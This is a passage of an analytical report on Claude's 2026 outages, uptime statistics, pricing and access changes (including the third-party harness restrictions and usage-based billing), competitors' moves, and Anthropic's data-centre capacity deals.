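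Faults like these are hard to detect with independent tests. They were in Claude Code, so a test through the API would have missed them. A commenter on Hacker News cited a public tracker that had found no problem with Claude Code, but if the tracker starts a new session for each test, it could not have triggered a bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Users can inspect some of what Claude Code sends, as the Reddit user did with the system prompt, but other choices are less visible. InfoQ reports complaints that Claude Code passed work to the smaller Haiku model more often than people expected, which they could see only in detailed logs.

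Later versions of Claude Code show users the share of requests that hit the cache and, where possible, the likely reason for the last miss. A subscriber would now have a good chance of spotting a bug like the one in March, but probably couldn't work out how much of their allowance it had used.

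## Outages and uptime

Between February and May 2026, Claude also went down, often for hours, even for people who had plenty of usage left. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Claude API was up for 98.95% of the 90 days ending on 8 April. Established cloud companies typically achieve 99.99%.

### What 98.95% means

Downtime of 1.05% over 90 days is 22.7 hours. At 99.99% uptime, the API would have been down for 13 minutes. Even the three largest cloud companies averaged less than that in 2024, at about 99.97%, according to Uptime Institute figures in Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*. At that rate the API would have been down for 39 minutes, so Claude's downtime was about 35 times as long.

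The 22.7 hours are a weighted total, and at least some people could use the API for part of that time. Anthropic publishes its uptime through Statuspage, a product of the software company Atlassian. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* gives the rule:

downtime = major outage minutes + 0.3 × partial outage minutes

A partial outage affects only some users. Statuspage does not count degraded performance, when a service is merely slow, as downtime. So 22.7 hours of downtime could mean 22.7 hours in which nothing worked, 76 hours in which some requests failed, or a mixture. The company running the page chooses the label for each incident and can edit the record later.

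The table converts Anthropic's API figures from several dates into hours. AI Productivity's *Claude Has Had Eight Major Outages in March Alone* (2026) and Remote OpenClaw's *Is Claude down?* (2026) quote the status page for 25 March and 16 April, and Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) gives the figure for late April. The last two rows use the figures Anthropic displayed on 10 June (Anthropic, 2026) and 26 August.

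| 90 days to | claude.ai | API | Claude Code | API downtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 99.23% | 99.28% | – | 15.6 hours |
| 8 April | – | 98.95% | – | 22.7 hours |
| 16 April | 98.73% | 98.94% | 99.11% | 22.9 hours |
| Late April | – | 99.05% | – | 20.5 hours |
| 10 June | 98.82% | 99.17% | 99.02% | 17.9 hours |
| 26 August | 99.36% | 99.46% | 99.38% | 11.7 hours |

The Journal's uptime figure was close to the low point. The 90-day total of API downtime rose by about seven hours in the two weeks before 8 April, even as older downtime dropped out of the window. The chat website, claude.ai, had lower uptime than the API in most of these periods, partly because it depends on a login system that API customers don't use.

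### The main incidents

The table lists the main incidents from late February to the end of April. The details come from Anthropic's reports, such as *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6* (2026) and *Claude.ai unavailable and elevated errors on the API* (2026). They also come from sites that track Anthropic's status page, such as IsDown (*Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026) and Pingoru (*Elevated timeouts on requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, 2026).

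| Start | Length | What failed | Cause Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | 2 h 24 min | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| 2 March | 3 h 58 min | Logins, then some API functions | High demand |
| 11 March | 2 h 54 min | claude.ai and logins for Claude Code | Slow database after maintenance |
| 25 March | About 9 h | Opus 4.6, in waves | None |
| 26 March | 2 h 53 min, then 9 h 46 min | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Network fault |
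| 31 March | 12 h 7 min | Timeouts on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| 7 April | 40 min | Logins, voice and chat | None |
| 8 April | About 3 h | Sonnet 4.6 | None |
| 28 April | 1 h 18 min | claude.ai, plus logins to the API and Claude Code | None |

The outage of 2 March followed a rush of new consumers. Anthropic told reporters that it stemmed from "unprecedented demand" over the previous week, according to International Business Times' *Is Claude Still Down?* (2026). The article also says the API stayed up throughout, but an update in Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, console, and claude code* (2026), posted almost two hours into the incident, said some API functions were not working. Anthropic had earlier traced the trouble to the paths for logging in and out. Login systems run on ordinary servers, so a surge of new users can overwhelm them even when there are enough AI chips.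 The outage may therefore not have been caused by a shortage of compute.

Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026) attributes the 11 March outage to a database that became very slow after routine maintenance, which stopped people from signing in. The API was unaffected. Complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of outages, passed 1,400, according to TechRadar's *Is Claude down?*. The blogger energyxai cited this outage as a sign that the off-peak promotion was meant to relieve Anthropic's servers, but a database fault is poor evidence for that.

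The network fault began on 26 March, came back a few hours after Anthropic declared it over, and lasted into the next day. It disrupted communication between parts of the system that runs the models. Pingoru's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation that engineers ended the disruption by moving the work to "healthy infrastructure", which means Anthropic had other capacity available. The incident's listed length overstates the disruption, because errors were back to normal three hours before Anthropic closed the incident, and shortly before that only 0.4% of Opus requests were failing.

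An error rate of 0.4% matters more to an agent than to someone chatting. If an agent makes 50 requests and never retries, it has an 18% chance of hitting at least one error.

No outage in May lasted as long as those of late March, but incidents continued. Anthropic's page lists seven in the last five days of the month, including errors on the new Opus 4.8 and a billing fault.

### How much of this came from the shortage

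Anthropic gave no cause for six of the nine incidents in the table. It blamed the Sonnet 4.5 errors of 21 January on a lack of allocated capacity, and no report from the spring is as direct. IsDown's *Sonnet 4.6 elevated rate of errors* (2026) reports that users saw error 529, the overload code, during the incident of 8 April, so that incident probably involved load too.

The timing also suggests that load was a cause. Of the eight incidents with a known start time, six began between 5 and 11 am Pacific time on a weekday, hours that make up 18% of the week. But one of those six was the database failure of 11 March. Software changes could also explain the pattern, since they can cause faults and engineers tend to make them during working hours. Anthropic didn't mention a faulty release in any of its explanations from these months, but it left so many incidents unexplained that there may well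 have been some.

Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability*, published in mid-March, concluded that the real issue was that infrastructure couldn't keep up with demand. But Claude was already unreliable before the shortage. In October 2025, Runtime reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had struggled to stay above 99% uptime over the previous year. It traced Anthropic's problems in August 2025 to three configuration mistakes.

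### Why a busy service recovers slowly

High load can prolong the disruption from a short fault, even if it didn't cause the fault. Suppose a service has 1,000 chips and a fault disables half of them for 30 minutes. If users need 700 chips, the service falls 100 chip-hours behind. Once the fault is over, it has 300 chips to spare and catches up in 20 minutes. If users need 950 chips, it falls 225 chip-hours behind and has only 50 to spare, so catching up takes four and a half hours.

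In general, if a fault cuts capacity from *C* to *F* for a time *T*, and users need *D*, which lies between the two, the time needed to catch up afterwards is

*T*(*D* − *F*)/(*C* − *D*)

Recovery time grows without limit as spare capacity, the denominator, approaches zero. A service with ample spare capacity also avoids some outages entirely. If it lost a tenth of its chips, users would not notice at a demand of 700 but would see errors at 950.

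The calculation assumes that everyone waits. People often give up, but software such as Claude Code retries automatically. If half of all attempts fail, it sends about two requests for every one it needs. A request that the server refuses immediately uses little compute, but one that times out partway through wastes the work the chips have already done. On 20 April, users saw Claude go through attempts one, two and three during a Sonnet 4.5 fault, according to IsDown's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 error spike* (2026). Moving conversations to other servers may also lose their prompt caches, which adds to the load when chips are already scarce.

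AI hardware makes spare capacity harder to use. Todd Underwood, then Anthropic's head of reliability, told Runtime in 2025 that AI chips come in large, tightly connected groups and can't be added one at a time like ordinary servers. Idle chips from one maker also couldn't immediately replace another's, because each kind needs its own software. An OpenAI executive said that GPUs have less built-in protection against errors than ordinary processors.

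The outage of 25 March looks like this kind of slow recovery. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) lists a fix in place at 15:37 UTC, a new investigation at 16:58 and the message "We got elevated errors back" at 19:53. Users returning after the fix could have overloaded the servers again, or the fix could have been incomplete.

The cause of an incident on 5 June is less clear. Five models failed together, and Opus 4.6 recovered in 17 minutes while Opus 4.5 took two hours and 21 minutes. Differences in spare capacity could explain the wide range of recovery times, though load alone is unlikely to explain why Opus 4.5 recovered last, since it was the oldest of the five and probably not the busiest.

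### Customers and rivals

The Decoder reported that outages since mid-February had led some business customers to switch providers. The only customer it named was Retool, which moved to OpenAI. Harshith Vaddiparthy, head of growth at the start-up JustPaid, complained about the outages in March, writing that "Reliability is the product now" and that benchmark scores came second.

There is no public count of customers who left. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, so any losses were small compared with its growth. Some customers probably stayed but sent part of their work elsewhere. Matan Grinberg, who runs the coding company Factory, told Runtime in 2025 that companies like his needed to reroute requests quickly when a provider returned errors. In the same article, Andrew Filev of Zencoder, another coding company, said customers put up with outages because they had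 no choice and because the tools made them more productive. If OpenAI really was more reliable, customers had an alternative by spring 2026.

OpenAI (2026) reported uptime of 99.99% for its APIs, 99.91% for ChatGPT and 100% for Codex between December 2025 and March 2026. These figures may not be comparable with Anthropic's, but if they are, OpenAI's API was down for minutes while Claude's was down for most of a day. OpenAI averages over all its models, customer tiers and types of error, and Runtime wrote in March that ChatGPT had "barely 'two nines'", or about 99%, over the previous quarter. Status pages also differ in how they count partial outages. *Status Pages*, a guide from the software company incident.io, counts a partial outage in full, while Atlassian's rule counts 30% of it.

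Figures from a single tracker avoid some of these problems. Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) counts 277 hours of outages from 18 March to about mid-October, while its *OpenAI API Outage History* (2026) counts 39 hours over a longer period, from 27 January. The Anthropic total is inflated because it covers more products, but a sevenfold gap is too large to dismiss. The only measure for Google's Gemini is a rough one based on user complaints. Gemini's days with clear signs of disruption rose from none in the first quarter of 2025 to seven in the first quarter of 2026, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*.

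### The record after new capacity arrived

Anthropic began announcing large amounts of new capacity in April and May. If a lack of chips had caused most of the outages, outages should have become rarer as the new chips came into use. Pingoru's *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) gives monthly outage figures.

| Month in 2026 | Incidents affecting claude.ai | Hours with an incident open |
|---|---|---|
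| April | 36 | 40 |
| May | 36 | 52 |
| June | 43 | 365 |
| July | 44 | 63 |
| August | 22 | 30 |
| September | 9 | 11 |
| October, to the 25th | 9 | 9 |

June's 365 hours can't be real downtime, because Anthropic's uptime figure for claude.ai implies only about 14 hours of downtime in the 90 days to 26 August, which include all of June. A minor incident probably stayed open for days.

The improvement came late. Mint's *Is Claude down?* reported that an outage on 23 June drew more than 8,000 reports on Downdetector in the United States, and that Anthropic had not disclosed the cause. On 29 July, errors affected every model for much of the evening (UTC). On 24 August, several models failed for almost three hours. Outlook Business' *Claude Down! Users Report Outage Across Chat, Code And API* reported that Anthropic did not say whether infrastructure, a software release or heavy traffic was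 responsible. One user warned that people running agents overnight would find their work undone in the morning.

By September, monthly incidents had fallen to about a quarter of their spring level. New chips probably helped, but growth in demand had also slowed, and the monthly counts don't show how much of the drop came from each.

Many of the faults that remained had nothing to do with chips. A cloud supplier's problem interrupted Cowork and the web version of Claude Code on 28 August, and a Windows update stopped Cowork from running commands on users' computers for almost a week in September. On 29 September, after engineers had dealt with a first wave of errors, another fault kept many people from signing in, and Anthropic asked those still signed in not to sign out. Billing faults could look like usage limits. On 7 October Anthropic admitted it had wrongly blocked some organizations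 for reaching their spending limits. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) records an incident of an hour and a quarter in which some customers who had bought extra credits still couldn't use Claude.

Claude had two outages on 13 November. People could not log in for about two hours, and an hour later errors affected claude.ai, the API, Claude Code and the connectors that link Claude to other programs for two and a half hours. Some scheduled tasks ran more than two hours late, and Claude skipped others, according to Anthropic (2026). Microsoft 365 was also down that day, which broke Claude's connection to Outlook, but Hindustan Times notes that Anthropic did not blame Microsoft for the wider failures. Anthropic published no other cause.

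The outage of 23 November looked more like overload. TuttoTech's *Problemi per Claude oggi 23 novembre 2026* (2026) reported that users saw a message saying the service was busy and advising them to try again or switch models, while the status page still showed everything working. IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 23 November 2026* (2026) shows that the outage affected all the main models and that service was back to normal after 78 minutes. Anthropic said it found the cause within eight minutes and deployed a fix ten minutes later, but did not say what the cause was. The trouble began at 1:50 am in California, far from the American morning peak. The quick fix could have been a software repair, or engineers could have assigned more servers, as they did in January.

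Anthropic reported overload on 10 November, the day after it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and the errors lasted four minutes. Fable 5.2 failed again for 16 minutes on 27 November, this time without a published cause, according to IsAIDownNow's *Anthropic API problems on 27 November 2026* (2026).

ChatGPT also had outages on 25 November, 30 November and 1 December, according to International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?*, so a customer who had left Claude for OpenAI in the spring would still have needed a backup.

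## Changes to prices and access

Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic also changed what customers paid for Claude and which programs they could use it with. Nearly every change moved heavy use from flat monthly fees toward per-token pricing. Some changes lasted, but Anthropic dropped others within hours or weeks.

### What a heavy user's tokens would cost

Willison (2026) calculated in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that his last 30 days of Claude Code use would have cost $1,199.79 through the API. He was paying $100 a month for a Max plan. He called himself a moderately heavy user who did not run agents day and night.

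The table compares his total with Anthropic's averages for developers at companies. The averages come from Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* for 2025 and from its newer documentation. The last row is an estimate of the most a $200 plan could use. Forbes reported the estimate, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* repeats it.

| Claude Code user | Monthly use at API prices | Multiple of a $20 fee | Multiple of a $200 fee |
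|---|---|---|---|
| Average company developer, 2025 | $50–60 | 2.5–3 | 0.25–0.3 |
| Average company developer, 2026 | $150–250 | 7.5–12.5 | 0.75–1.25 |
| Willison, spring 2026 | $1,200 | 60 | 6 |
| Heaviest Max 20x user, 2026 | $5,000 | 250 | 25 |

A Pro subscriber would reach the weekly limit long before using $1,200 worth of tokens. Zed, which makes a code editor, estimated that people who ran agents got 15 to 30 times as much usage from a subscription as the same money bought at API prices. Digital Applied's *Claude Credit Overhaul* (2026) calculates that this is $300 to $600 worth of usage a month for someone on the $20 plan.

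The $5,000 figure is plausible. The blogger Alderson cites a forum user who claimed to use 150 to 200 million tokens a day. If 1% of 150 million daily tokens is output and 95% of the input comes from the prompt cache, then at Opus 4.6's prices the cached input costs about $71 a day, the new input $37 and the output $37, for a total of about $4,400 over 30 days. Alderson assumed that 10% was output and got $400 to $600 a day, which would be at least $12,000 a month, well above the $4,200 to $6,000 he gives. An output share of 1% fits his monthly figure much better and is close to the share in the invented 50-step bug fix.

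API prices are much higher than Anthropic's costs. Alderson compared Opus 4.6 with two large open models, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which outside companies host for about a tenth of Opus's price, presumably at a profit. On that basis, the heaviest $200-a-month subscribers, who use $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices, cost Anthropic about $500 each, so it loses $300 a month on each of them instead of $4,800. The comparison is a guess because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models. But computing for paying customers took about 15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, which suggests that the guess is roughly right.

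During a shortage, the cost of serving a heavy subscriber includes lost sales as well as the cost of running the chips. If Anthropic had to turn away API customers who would have paid $5,000 for the same tokens, the subscriber was costing it up to $5,000 in lost sales. A plan that Anthropic could afford with spare chips could therefore become very expensive during a shortage.

### The block on third-party harnesses

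OpenClaw is an outside developer's open-source harness, a program that runs Claude as an agent. Some outside harnesses signed in with a subscriber's Claude account, as Claude Code does, so their requests counted toward the subscriber's flat-rate plan and cost nothing extra. Anthropic began blocking outside harnesses from using subscription logins in January 2026. Digital Applied dates a ban on OpenClaw and similar tools to February.

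Boris Cherny announced the wider cut-off on X late on Friday 3 April, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026). It took effect at noon Pacific time the next day. Hacker News' *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions* reproduces the email to customers, in which Anthropic said it would start with OpenClaw and extend the rule to all other harnesses. Cherny explained that subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools".

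Subscribers could still use Claude in OpenClaw if they paid through the API or bought extra usage. Anthropic was already selling extra usage to Team and Enterprise customers in August 2025, and in April 2026 it also became a way to pay for outside tools. To ease the change, Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and up to 30% off prepaid bundles, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Shifts Claude AI to Pay-As-You-Go Pricing for Third-Party Tools*. With the full discount, someone whose agent used $1,000 worth of tokens a month would pay $700 on top of the subscription.

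Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw and had joined OpenAI in February, called the decision a betrayal of open-source developers. The Next Web (2026) reported that thousands of users faced costs up to 50 times higher. Zed's estimate was much lower, at 15 to 30 times, so 50-fold increases were probably rare.

Weekly limits already capped each subscriber's usage, with or without OpenClaw, but a flat fee also depends on most subscribers staying well below the cap. Alderson used about half of his weekly allowance on Max 20x and found it physically hard to use that much. Suppose 100 subscribers pay $200 each, a full allowance costs Anthropic $500 to provide, and subscribers normally use a fifth of it. Anthropic spends $100 on each subscriber and keeps $100. If 25 of them install a harness that uses the whole allowance, the average cost rises to $200 and the profit disappears, although nobody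 has exceeded a limit.

A subscriber who left Claude Code running all night would have had the same effect, but the April rule did not apply to them. Anthropic could have lowered the weekly limit for everyone, but that would also have affected people who used Claude heavily by hand.

In November 2026, Anthropic's published rules still barred other developers from offering a Claude login in their apps or sending users' requests through the users' own Free, Pro or Max plans. But a company could host an unmodified copy of Claude Code for people to sign in to themselves.

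### The Pro plan test

On the afternoon of 21 April, Anthropic stopped listing Claude Code, without any announcement, as part of the $20 Pro plan on its price page. The cheapest individual plan that included it then appeared to cost $100. Zitron (2026) reported in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* that the company had also edited a support page about using Claude Code "with your Pro or Max plan" to mention only Max.

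Avasare (2026), Anthropic's head of growth, then wrote on X that the company was running a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and that existing subscribers would keep their access. He said that when Max launched a year earlier, it was meant for heavy chat use, it did not include Claude Code, and agents that ran for hours did not exist. The Decoder quotes him as calling weekly caps and tighter peak limits "small adjustments" to plans that weren't designed for the way people now used Claude.

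Many people doubted the 2% figure because every visitor to the site saw the new price grid. Anthropic restored the pages within hours, and Avasare said changing them for everyone had been a mistake. He did not say the test had ended.

The reaction was strongly negative. In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month*, Willison (2026) wrote that the episode had shaken his trust in Anthropic's openness about prices. He had recently taught journalists to use coding agents and did not want to teach a tool that most of them couldn't afford. He also noted that Pro still included Cowork, which he considered a rebranded Claude Code. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on Codex, promised that it would stay in OpenAI's free and $20 plans and said, "We have the compute and efficient models to support it."

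Pro kept Claude Code in the end. Runbear lists it as part of every paid plan in November 2026.

The test could not have saved much compute, because it affected only a small share of new customers, and those who bought Max might have used more than they would have on Pro. Anthropic was more likely trying to find out how many people would pay $100, which it would need to know before making a permanent change. If the company had made the change for everyone, it could have reduced the load by pricing out casual users, but many of them probably used far less than their limits allowed.

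### Usage-based billing for enterprises

Large organizations used to pay up to $200 a month per employee, which included a set amount of usage. Under the newer Enterprise plan, they pay $20 a month per employee plus API rates for every token. The Information first reported the change in mid-April and linked it to rising demand. But a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Anthropic had introduced the new billing in November 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users* reports that archived support pages show the new terms in place by January.

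By February all new Enterprise customers were on usage-based billing. Existing customers moved to it when they renewed their contracts, so many noticed the change only in the spring. Forrester's *Anthropic's Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* dates the change to May, which conflicts with the archived pages.

The effect depended on how much employees used Claude. At Anthropic's average of $150 to $250 a month, a developer would cost $170 to $270, about the same as under the old $200 fee. Someone who used as much as Willison would cost $1,220. Fredrik Filipsson, whose company helps businesses negotiate software licences, told The Information that some customers' costs could triple. A company with only $200 seats would pay three times as much if its users averaged about $580 worth of tokens a month. For the old standard seat, which cost $40 according to Forrester, $100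 worth would be enough.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the new structure suited the way companies used Claude. Employees share one pool of usage, so a company no longer pays for allowances that light users don't use, and heavy users don't run into limits. This helps businesses with many occasional users, but Forrester's clients reacted badly, and some said Anthropic had presented a large price increase for heavy users as a benefit.

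IT Brief UK pointed out that usage-based billing could also let Anthropic sign larger contracts when chips are short, because it wouldn't first need to secure enough chips to cover a generous allowance for every seat. Customers take on the risk that their usage will grow faster than they expect, as Uber's did. Willison thinks reports about Uber's overspent AI budget were overblown, because the company had set the budget in 2025, before agents like Claude Code had become so useful.

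### The Agent SDK credit

In mid-May Anthropic announced a broader change for subscribers, due on 15 June. It would separate interactive use, where a person types to Claude, from what the company called programmatic use. Programmatic use included the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), `claude -p` (a command that lets a script run Claude Code), automated jobs on GitHub, and outside apps built on the Agent SDK.

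Programmatic use would no longer count toward a subscriber's ordinary limits. Subscribers would instead receive a monthly credit for this use, charged at API prices and worth $20 on Pro, $100 on Max 5x and $200 on Max 20x, according to The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use*. Unused credit would expire at the end of the month. Anyone who ran out could pay for more or wait until the next month.

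Because each credit matched the plan's price, the cost is easy to work out. If *f* is the monthly fee and *u* is the value of a subscriber's programmatic use at API prices, the subscriber pays

*f* + max(0, *u* − *f*) = max(*f*, *u*)

Someone on the $100 plan who ran $60 worth of scripts a month would pay nothing extra and would have more room for ordinary use. If they ran $1,200 worth, their bill would rise from $100 to $1,200. Lydia Hallie's assurance that "you don't pay extra" was therefore true only for light users of these tools. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex.

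Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, and it did not take effect. The company's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* states that the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and third-party apps still drew on subscription limits. Digital Applied reports that Anthropic was reworking the plan "to better support how users build with Claude subscriptions" and had promised notice before any future change. Forrester's article describes the credit as if it were in force.

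The notice doesn't mention OpenClaw or explain how the pause affects the April restriction. It is also not fully consistent with Anthropic's November rules, which tell developers to use API keys even for products built on the Agent SDK. Subscribers could run their own scripts, but it was less clear whether they could use another company's app.

On 7 October, Anthropic introduced a similar credit that adds to the subscription, whereas the May credit would have replaced part of it. Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans* lists $100 a month for Max 5x and $200 for Max 20x. Anthropic renamed these plans Max and Ultra that month, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Team plans receive $20 or $100 per seat, up to $500 for the whole team, and Pro receives nothing. Subscribers can still use the Agent SDK through their plan and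 spend the credit separately on the API.

### How Opus 4.7 raised the cost of the same work

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April at the same list price as Opus 4.6, which was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. But the new model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, produced more tokens from the same text. Willison estimates that this made Opus 4.7 about 1.4 times as expensive. At that ratio, a codebase of 700,000 tokens in Opus 4.6 would be 980,000 tokens in Opus 4.7, and reading it without the cache would cost $4.90 instead of $3.50.

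Longer answers would add to the increase. If Opus 4.7 also wrote 20% more text, its output would cost about 1.7 times as much. Anthropic has said that the model tends to write at length, but has not said how much longer its answers are on average.

A better model can make up for some of this by finishing in fewer steps. In the 50-step bug fix, an agent using the new tokenizer would read about as many tokens in 42 steps as it had read in 50 with the old one. If Opus 4.7 needed fewer attempts, the cost of a finished task may have risen by much less than 40%, or even fallen.

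API and Enterprise customers paid for the additional tokens directly. Subscribers would have reached their limits sooner unless Anthropic raised the allowances to compensate. Processing the extra tokens also took more compute, so the change was a poor way to save it. The change was effectively a price increase that customers could easily miss. OpenAI's increase the following week was clear from its price list, where GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4.

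### What rivals did

Other companies selling coding agents raised prices or tightened limits in the same two months. The table's sources are Willison and IT Brief UK, baeseokjae for the code editor Windsurf, and Noqta for OpenAI's new plan.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Windsurf | Raises prices and introduces daily and weekly quotas |
| 2 April | OpenAI | Starts metering Codex by the token instead of the message |
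| 9 April | OpenAI | Launches a $100 plan with five times the Codex usage of the $20 plan |
| 10 April | GitHub | Tightens usage limits for its Copilot coding assistant |
| 21–22 April | GitHub | Tightens Copilot limits again and pauses new individual sign-ups |
| 23 April | OpenAI | Extends token metering to existing Enterprise customers |

GitHub also restricted Opus 4.7 to its $39 individual plan and dropped the older Opus models. *Changes to GitHub Copilot Individual plans* (Willison, 2026) quotes GitHub's explanation, which was almost the same as Avasare's. GitHub said that long sessions with several agents working in parallel used far more resources than it had designed its plans for. On 1 June the company moved Copilot to usage-based billing, two weeks before Anthropic backed away from its own plan.

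The problem also predated the shortage. Cursor, another code editor, changed its pricing in June 2025. Customers who were used to being cut off after 500 requests ran up large bills, and Cursor offered refunds. Willison described this at the time and already suspected that investors' subsidies for tokens were coming to an end.

These cases show that agents were making flat fees hard to sustain across the industry, but they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide chip shortage. Copilot and Cursor sell access to Claude and other companies' models. Alderson says Cursor pays at or near the full API price, so a customer who uses $5,000 worth of Claude costs Cursor about $5,000. Cursor would have needed to charge heavy users more even if chips had been plentiful.

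OpenAI is a closer comparison because it runs its own models. It also moved toward charging by the token, but it kept Codex in its free and $20 plans and used Anthropic's troubles to attract customers. Sottiaux's claim that OpenAI had enough compute was partly salesmanship, since the company was closing its video app that same week to free up compute.

GitHub's pause on sign-ups was stricter than anything Anthropic did to new customers. But GitHub officially announced the pause, while people learned of Anthropic's Pro test from an edited web page and an employee's posts. Anthropic's restriction on outside harnesses was also unusual because it depended on which program a subscriber used as well as how much they used it.

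### Rationing, repricing or favouring its own tools

The changes that affected individual subscribers look most like rationing. The OpenClaw cut-off came in the week when Claude's uptime was lowest, and the Pro test followed less than three weeks later. After Anthropic began adding capacity in May, it paused the Agent SDK change and later gave subscribers more API credit. If the company had only been concerned that automated use was too cheap at subscription prices, it would have had the same reason to go ahead in June. But competition could also explain the retreat, since OpenAI was offering free Codex to the same customers.

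Anthropic was willing to serve OpenClaw users who paid API prices, which shows that it would find chips for them at the right price. But charging more also reduces the load, because many people run fewer agents when they have to pay for each token. The policy could therefore have been meant to raise revenue, save compute, or both.

Enterprise billing is the best evidence for a lasting correction. Anthropic introduced it before the surge of early 2026, in a quarter when its growth had slowed, and in November 2026 it still charged large customers $20 a seat plus API rates. Forrester sees the old fixed fee as a temporary introductory offer. It expects the whole market to eventually charge separately for access and use, and notes that OpenAI and Google already measure consumption in similar ways.

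Individual subscribers, however, have kept most of their discount. The $20 plan still includes Claude Code, and flat-rate plans still cover scripts that run through the Agent SDK. An individual can switch to Codex in an afternoon, while large companies often sign year-long contracts, which may be why Anthropic has been able to charge companies the full price.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour its own tools. Willison cites a report from August 2025 that Cursor and GitHub Copilot together brought in $1.2 billion of Anthropic's $4 billion in revenue. Claude Code competes with both, and he thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have realized they can earn more by selling to businesses directly.

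The May plan gives mixed evidence of such favouritism. It would have put Anthropic's own `claude -p` on the same credit as outside apps, so in that case the company was separating automated use from use by people. But Zed pointed out that a person using Claude Code inside its editor would also have had to spend the credit. The same person could have typed the same requests at the same speed into Claude Code in a terminal and stayed within the flat-rate plan, so automation can't explain the difference.

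## New data-centre deals and the limits that followed

Higher prices could reduce the load on Anthropic's chips, but the company also needed more chips. From late 2025 it signed dozens of contracts with cloud companies, chipmakers, data-centre start-ups and former cryptocurrency miners, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. It also looked into converting old coal plants and factories. Most of the capacity it bought was for 2027 or later. The exception was an agreement with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which gave Anthropic a working data centre within weeks. Anthropic raised several of its usage limits the day it announced the deal.

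### What Anthropic bought and when it arrives

Companies often measure data centres by the electrical power they can draw, because power limits how many chips a site can run. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expected to have more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026, enough to supply every home in Chicago, and aimed to double that in 2027.

The table lists the main deals. The costs are the latest figures for each supplier, mostly from Tom's Hardware, and may include later additions to the original deal. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* gives the lower figure for the size of the Google and Broadcom deal, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes the TeraWulf lease.

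| Announced | Partner | Chips | Size | First capacity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Google | TPUs | Over 1 GW | 2026 | Tens of billions of dollars |
| November 2025 | Fluidstack | – | Sites in Texas and New York | 2026 | $50 billion |
| November 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Nvidia GPUs | – | Minimum payments start in November 2026 | At least $44.9 billion to May 2033 |
| April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | TPUs | 3.5 to 5 GW | Mostly from 2027 | At least $121.3 billion to Google; about $161.2 billion in Broadcom leases |
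| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Mainly Trainium | Up to 5 GW | Within three months; nearly 1 GW by the end of 2026 | At least $110 billion to April 2036 |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | Over 300 MW at first | Within a month | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 |
| July 2026 | TeraWulf | – | About 401 MW in Kentucky | 2027 | 20-year lease |
| By September 2026 | AMD | AMD GPUs | – | 2027 | Expected to exceed $20 billion |
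| By October 2026 | Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | – | – | Up to $44.6 billion, into 2033 |
| By October 2026 | Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | – | – | About $41.3 billion, into 2034 |

Amazon's deal and the April deal with Google and Broadcom were by far the largest, at up to 10 gigawatts together. But Amazon planned to supply less than a fifth of its share by the end of 2026, and Google and Broadcom would start supplying capacity in 2027. SpaceX's first 300 megawatts were only about 3% of the capacity in these three deals, but they were the part that could help in May.

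More capacity was due from Amazon, Fluidstack and the first of the Broadcom leases before the end of 2026. But at the end of June, about $321.4 billion of Anthropic's signed leases had not yet begun, Global Data Center Hub reports.

Smaller cloud companies and former cryptocurrency miners can often deliver sooner than Amazon or Microsoft because they already have land and power, according to Muppidi and Huang. TeraWulf, however, will not deliver its Kentucky capacity until 2027 and 2028. Either side can cancel $34.9 billion of Lambda's $41.3 billion deal if Lambda fails to secure the lease on a building in time. Such delays would leave Anthropic with less capacity, though under contracts like Nscale's it would not have to pay during the delay.

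### Why SpaceX could help within weeks

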